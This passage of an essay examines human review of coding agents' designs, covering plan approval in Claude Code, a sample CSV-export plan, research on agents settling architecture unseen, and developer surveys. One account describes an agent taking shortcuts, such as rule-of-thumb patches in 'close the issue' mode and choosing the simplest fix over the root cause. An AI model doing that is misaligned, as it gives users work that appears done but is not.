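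The same bad commit can have different explanations. If a handler queries the database directly, the developer may have left that decision to the agent, or the agent may have ignored a rule against it. A better specification would probably help only in the first case.

Watanabe and colleagues recommend collecting datasets that follow each change from the initial prompt to the merge. Researchers could then compare short and detailed requests within the same project and find out how often a vague request still led to a good design. They can't learn this from a repository alone, because nobody opens a bug report when a query is in the right place.

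## Human design review in surveys and reports from practice

Repositories seldom preserve prompts, but developers can describe what they asked for, what the agent decided for them, and when they noticed. Many conclude that a person has to oversee the design. In a design review, a person examines the structure of a change rather than checking that it works. The developer can approve a plan before any code is written, steer the agent while it works, or read the finished change.

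A developer reviewing a plan can move a database query by editing one sentence. Once the agent is writing code, the same change means interrupting it and discarding some of that code, and afterward it means asking for a rewrite of something that already works. Wang, Yang and colleagues argue in *Position* that current agents support steering poorly. They want agents to stop where the work could go several ways, so that users don't have to accept or reject a plan the agent has already carried out.

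### Plan approval in Claude Code

Anthropic's documentation on permission modes describes how a developer gets a plan from Claude Code and approves it:

1. The developer presses Shift+Tab until the status bar shows plan mode, or starts a prompt with `/plan`.
2. Claude reads files, runs commands to explore the project and writes a plan. In most sessions it can't edit the source code until the developer approves. The exception is terminal sessions in which the user has made it possible to bypass permissions.
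3. Claude presents the plan. The developer can approve it and let Claude work alone, approve it and check each edit by hand, or tell Claude what to change and keep planning. Ctrl+G opens the plan in a text editor, so the developer can also rewrite it directly.
4. After approval, the session leaves plan mode and Claude starts editing.

Developers have to choose this. Recent versions normally start in auto mode, in which a second model, rather than the user, reviews Claude's actions. That model checks for dangerous actions, such as ones that go beyond the request, but not for badly placed queries. Auto mode also nudges Claude to keep going without asking clarifying questions. A team can make planning the default by changing a project setting.

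xAI's *Plan Mode* describes a similar feature and recommends it for ambiguous architecture, unclear requirements and high-impact restructuring. It advises skipping the plan for clear changes with one obvious path. The trouble is that the request for a CSV download looks like a clear change, so a developer following this advice would probably skip the plan.

### Half a page on the CSV export

Suppose the shop's developer asks for a plan anyway and gets this:

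```text
Goal: customers can download their orders as a CSV file.

1. Add a page at /orders/download in shop/handlers/orders.py.
   It queries the orders table for the logged-in user's orders
   and leaves out drafts.
2. Above 10,000 orders, start a background job instead. The job
   in shop/exports/csv_job.py runs the same query, saves the file
   and emails a link.
3. Add a download button to the order history page.
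4. Test with a customer who has 12 orders and one who has 10,001.

Files: shop/handlers/orders.py, shop/exports/csv_job.py,
templates/orders.html, tests/test_orders.py
```

A reviewer who knows the shop can find several problems in a few minutes. Steps 1 and 2 contain the same query, so the code is duplicated from the start. "The logged-in user's orders" doesn't cover company accounts, and excluding only drafts leaves cancelled orders in. The plan doesn't specify who can open the emailed link. The list of files includes nothing from `shop/orders/`, where the code for finding orders belongs. The reviewer can fix the structure by adding one sentence to the plan, which puts the query in a function in `shop/orders/` that both the page and the job call.

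All of this is harder to see in the finished change. The two queries would sit in different files, separated by the code for the job, the email and the tests, and each would look correct on its own. A list of changed lines also doesn't show a file the agent should have created but didn't.

The plan also leaves some details unspecified, such as time zones. It includes only the decisions the agent selected, and the code may not follow it. Someone still has to read the finished change, but they can now compare it with a design they have agreed to. Human review of the plan matters because, in SlopCodeBench, plans that nobody reviewed made the code tidier but not more reliable.

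### Decisions made before anyone looks

Some design decisions never appear in a plan. Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Without Architects*, surveyed six tools and describe five ways in which agents settle architecture without review:

- Different models write structurally different code, so picking another model from a menu can change the design.
- An agent may divide a task among sub-agents that each work on certain files, and this division shapes the boundaries between modules.
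- Without explicit rules, agents fall back on what was common in their training data.
- Templates and whole-project generation settle many things at once. Someone who types "a todo app with auth" gets a database, a login system and a way to host the app, with no reasons on record.
- The tool determines how the program connects to outside services.

Konrad and colleagues also had Claude Code build a customer-service chatbot from three different prompts:

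| The prompt asked for | Lines of code | Files | Parts the agent added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers from a list of common questions | 141 | 2 | A loader and a chat handler |
| Answers as structured data, checked against a schema | 472 | 4 | A schema, retries and a fallback |
| An agent with three tools, such as account lookup | 827 | 6 | A tool registry, an agent loop and a database |

Konrad and colleagues conclude that wording alone produced different systems for the same task. This conclusion is too strong because the prompts specified different features, and a chatbot that looks up accounts needs more code than one that answers common questions. They ran each prompt only once and present the case as an illustration. They also acknowledge that the prompts carried architectural expectations.

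The retries, the fallback and the database are more informative because the paper's summaries of the prompts don't mention them. They may all be sensible, but they add structure, which fits the idea that agents fill gaps with conventional choices better than the idea that they take the shortest path. A reviewer therefore has to look for unnecessary parts as well as missing ones.

Konrad and colleagues suggest stating the consequences of a prompt before the agent writes any code. For the second chatbot, those consequences would be that structured output adds a validator, a retry handler, a fallback, about 330 lines of code and two new ways to fail. They also want teams to set size limits that trigger a review, and to record agents' decisions as they would record their own.

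### Intent debt

A missing record of a design decision causes trouble even if the decision was good. Storey (2026), in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, uses "intent debt" for the lack of written goals, constraints and reasons that people and agents need to change a system safely. Technical debt is in the code, cognitive debt (Storey's term for a team's loss of shared understanding) is in people, and intent debt is in documents that are missing or out of date.

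Storey taught a course in which student teams built software products. In week eight, one team found that simple changes were breaking things in unexpected places. The students blamed messy code, but when Storey talked to them, nobody could explain why the team had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together. Something similar happened to Naur's compiler, though over years rather than weeks.

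The shop would have intent debt if its export left out refunded orders and nobody had recorded why. If a customer asked for those orders two years later, the team couldn't tell from the code whether the accountants had requested the exclusion, in which case changing it might cause problems elsewhere, or an agent had guessed, in which case nobody would mind. Storey notes that a team can still clean up messy code years later, but recovering a lost reason can be impossible. Luciq, a software vendor, had this problem when it used agents to rewrite one of its own products, because the old code recorded decisions but not the reasons for them.

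Plan approval is a convenient time to write the reason down, because the reviewer has just thought about it. Storey warns against having AI write the explanations afterward, because this can make a team appear to understand when it doesn't. Some practitioners object to recording reasons at all, arguing that how a system reached its current state doesn't matter and that a team can reconstruct whatever it needs to know.

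The student team is a single anecdote, and its code may also have been messy, so we can't tell which kind of debt caused its problems. A later paper, *Cognitive Tours* (Storey, 2026), presents a prototype for repairing both cognitive and intent debt. The prototype links user needs, design decisions, code, tests and open questions into guided paths. AI can suggest stops on a path and flag outdated ones, but people decide what matters and check the connections.

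### One project built twice

*Eight years of wanting, three months of building with AI* (Maganti, 2026) is the most detailed first-hand account. Maganti, an engineer who works on the performance tool Perfetto, wanted better developer tools for the database SQLite. The project took about 250 hours over three months, and Maganti built it twice.

In January, Maganti delegated almost all of the design and all of the implementation to Claude Code. The result worked and had a parser, a formatter, a web playground and more than 500 tests. Late that month, Maganti read the code in detail and found functions scattered across files for no clear reason and a few files that had grown to several thousand lines. Maganti also didn't understand large parts of the code that extracted SQLite's grammar. The codebase solved the immediate problem but was too fragile to extend, so Maganti threw it away.

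For the second version, Maganti made all the design decisions, reviewed every change thoroughly, fixed problems immediately and set up automatic checks. After each large batch of generated code, Maganti asked whether it was ugly. Sometimes the agent could clean it up alone. At other times Maganti saw a large-scale abstraction that the agent had missed, described it and had the agent restructure the code. The core features came together in February, and the first release followed in mid-March.

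The tests had given Maganti false confidence. Several times during the first version, Maganti thought of a new test case and realized that the design of a whole component was wrong. Because refactoring took little effort, it was also tempting to put off design decisions, and the code stayed confusing in the meantime. Even in the second version, the agent produced a messy public interface for other programmers to use, and Maganti spent several days fixing it by hand.

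The two versions differed in more than review, so comparing them doesn't isolate its effect. The second was written mostly in a different language, Rust. More importantly, Maganti had just spent a month learning what the problem required, so some of the improvement would probably have come from any second attempt. Maganti also credits the first version with proving that the approach could work.

### Other accounts

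HumanLayer, a company that makes tools for developers who use agents, went further with light supervision. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Dex Horthy* (2026), HumanLayer's team let agents build software for three or four months and deliberately left questionable code in place to see whether the agents would recover. They didn't, and HumanLayer archived all of the code, which had grown to between 30,000 and 40,000 lines and included four processes that communicated through several different channels. The company sells a platform that keeps engineers in charge of architecture, and the article promotes a talk by its founder, so the story also serves as marketing. Leaving bad code in place on purpose made failure more likely as well.

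CNCF (2026), the foundation that hosts the server-management system Kubernetes, published a similar account from a developer who built a dashboard working alone with two agents. Work the developer would have expected to take three days took two hours. After about two weeks, builds began to break in ways that were hard to trace.

*Context Before Code* (2026), an experience report on two systems, describes working prototypes that were quick to produce but needed repeated correction. The generated code had little architecture beyond what the prompts described and tended toward minimal functionality. People had to audit the code systematically to check that it kept different customers' data separate.

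*Two Weeks of Working With Coding Agents on One Project* describes how a researcher steered coding agents, mostly Claude Code, while working about 15 hours a day. The project involved analyzing code in a special-purpose language. The agent kept using text patterns where it needed a proper parser, and when the patterns failed, it added rules of thumb, such as treating any word shorter than three characters as a variable. The researcher calls this "close the issue" mode. Some uses of text patterns were fine, which made the bad ones hard to spot, so the researcher began stopping the agent whenever it used a text pattern and inspecting the code before letting it continue.

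The same account gives unusually direct evidence that agents take the shortest path. When the researcher asked for the root cause of a bug, the agent could often identify it, but then said that fixing it would be a lot of work and that it would rather make the simplest fix. When given a high-level idea of a better design, the agent implemented it well, so it didn't lack the ability. The researcher estimates that the coding would have taken about a month without agents, so two weeks of close supervision still saved time. The models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, are now about a year old.

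Engineers can review agents' code closely without redesigning it. Willison quotes an account of using agents to move Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the language Zig to Rust. Bun's tests were written in TypeScript, so they could check both versions. The engineer still spent most of the 11 days monitoring the agents and reading their output. But the new code closely matched the old, so most of the architecture already existed and the agents had far fewer gaps in the specification to fill.

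These accounts come from people who had something striking to report. A developer whose lightly supervised project kept working has less reason to write about it.

### What surveys report

Surveys reach more people but say less about design. In the summer of 2026, the research firm Coleman Parkes ran one for Undo, a company that sells debugging tools, as InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) notes. The respondents were 300 senior engineering leaders at large US and UK companies that develop mission-critical software. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI code causes real world production outages*, reports these results:

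- 81% said their organization had a production incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months.
- 79% said release cycles were no faster than before AI.
- Their engineers spent an average of 16.9 hours a week debugging and 9.8 hours producing code.
- 35% of AI-generated code reached production before the engineers fully understood it.

A company that sells debugging tools benefits from such findings. The results also lack a baseline. Large companies have outages without AI, and the fact that 81% had at least one AI-linked incident doesn't show whether AI-written code fails more often per change. There is no earlier figure to compare the debugging hours with. The 35% is an estimate by leaders, who may not know what their engineers understand.

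In a 2025 survey by another vendor, Atlassian, which sells planning and collaboration software, 99% of developers reported saving time with AI and 68% reported saving more than ten hours a week. These results are much more positive than those of the previous survey, but the two don't strictly contradict each other. Individual developers can save time while releases stay just as slow, as one would expect if review holds up releases.

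Sonar's *Results from the 2026 State of Code Developer Survey are here!* describes a bottleneck in checking code, based on a survey of more than 1,100 developers in October 2025. Sonar sells code analysis, so it has a commercial interest in this result. Wang and colleagues cite Sonar's finding that less experienced developers reported both the largest productivity gains and the most trouble reviewing agents' work. This suggests that the developers with the most reason to delegate may be the least able to judge the designs that agents produce.

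Surveys not backed by sellers of debugging or code-analysis products indicate that developers have a lot of AI-generated code to check. *The Hype Meets the Data* (2026) reports that the 7,258 web developers in the State of AI 2026 survey estimated that AI generated 56% of their code on average, up from about 28% a year earlier. In the 2025 survey by the programming site Stack Overflow, 66% of respondents said they encountered AI solutions that were almost right, and 45.2% said that debugging AI-generated code took more time, according to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026).

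Our World in Data cautions that Stack Overflow's survey respondents aren't a random sample, since frequent visitors to the site are more likely to see the survey. Stack Overflow also changed its main question in 2026, from asking about AI tools in the development process to asking about AI tools or agents at work, so a change in reported use from earlier years may partly reflect the new wording.

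### Why reviewing can be harder than writing

Programmers have to consider at least some of the alternatives when they write code themselves, but a reviewer sees only the option the agent chose and has to imagine the others. Three Dots Labs, which publishes programming guides, argues that developers have traded writing code for reviewing larger amounts of it, which is harder. Wang and colleagues report that agents' successful patches on SWE-bench Verified are consistently longer than the reference patches. If the agent also wrote the tests, the reviewer has to confirm that they check for what the team wanted.

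Suppose a developer runs four agents that each change 500 lines a day. At a careful pace of 300 lines an hour, reading all 2,000 lines takes about 6.7 hours, so in practice the developer will skim. Luciq's engineers reviewed everything their agents wrote in late 2025 and corrected it constantly, and they didn't get the speed they had hoped for.

Developers can also lose their understanding of the code while the work seems to go well. Maganti several times lost track of where things were in the code and could then no longer give the agent precise instructions. Tiredness made the prompts vaguer, which led to worse output and more attempts. Storey cites research by Shaw and Nave in which people who accepted AI output with little scrutiny became more confident even when the AI was wrong. A reviewer like this may approve a plan as readily as users approve permission prompts.

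There is some evidence that relying on AI weakens the skills a reviewer needs. Scientific American describes an Anthropic study that quizzed developers on their understanding of code. Those who had used AI were furthest behind those who hadn't on questions about debugging.

However, reviewing isn't always harder. Maganti could check each generated rule for SQLite's grammar within a minute or two, because it was clear beforehand what the rule should produce. But the architecture took weeks of dead ends, as Maganti didn't yet know what a good answer looked like. Review works best when the reviewer could have specified the answer, which is a reason to settle the design before reading the code.

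### Smaller changes, earlier review and AI reviewers

Engineers interviewed by Atlassian said they now plan more and break work into smaller, more specific tasks. Small changes are easier to check for bugs, but they can hide a design problem. The shop's three copies of the query could each be added in a separate, tidy 15-line change, so the team also needs to look at the whole system from time to time.

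Earlier review saves more reading. If the four agents in the example produce eight half-page plans a day and each takes five minutes to read, the developer spends 40 minutes on them. Reading plans doesn't replace the 6.7 hours, because the code can still contain bugs, but it lets the developer make corrections when they take the least work. Maganti's second version supports this approach, with the reservations above. Maganti also made a habit of reading new code immediately and asking, "how would I have done this differently?"

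AI reviewers could take over some of the review work. *Conserved amount, negotiable placement. Prompting perturbs one architecture, an AI reviewer both* measured eleven structural properties in each of two architectures as agents repeatedly changed the architectures under four kinds of instruction. The instructions altered the structure of only one, while an AI reviewer that considered whether related code belonged together altered both. These changes weren't necessarily improvements. In the ContextCov experiment, comments from a model reviewer didn't help the agent solve more tasks.

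An AI reviewer also can't replace the understanding that people gain by reviewing each other's work. Storey values human code review partly for that reason.

### What a direct test would need

None of these accounts has a comparison group, and Wang and colleagues point out that research on coding agents focuses on how well the agents work alone. Of the experiments, Canedo's comes closest to testing design review, but it varied a document rather than whether a person examined the agent's design. Canedo also assumed that architectural guidance is valuable and included the runs without it only to check that assumption.

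A direct test could assign the same features at random to three groups of agents. In the first, a person who knows the project approves the plan. In the second, that person spends the same amount of time reviewing the finished change. In the third, the agent works alone. As in a fair trial of spec-driven development, other developers would then extend the code, and researchers would count the reviewers' hours as part of the work. The features should include some that look too simple to need a plan.
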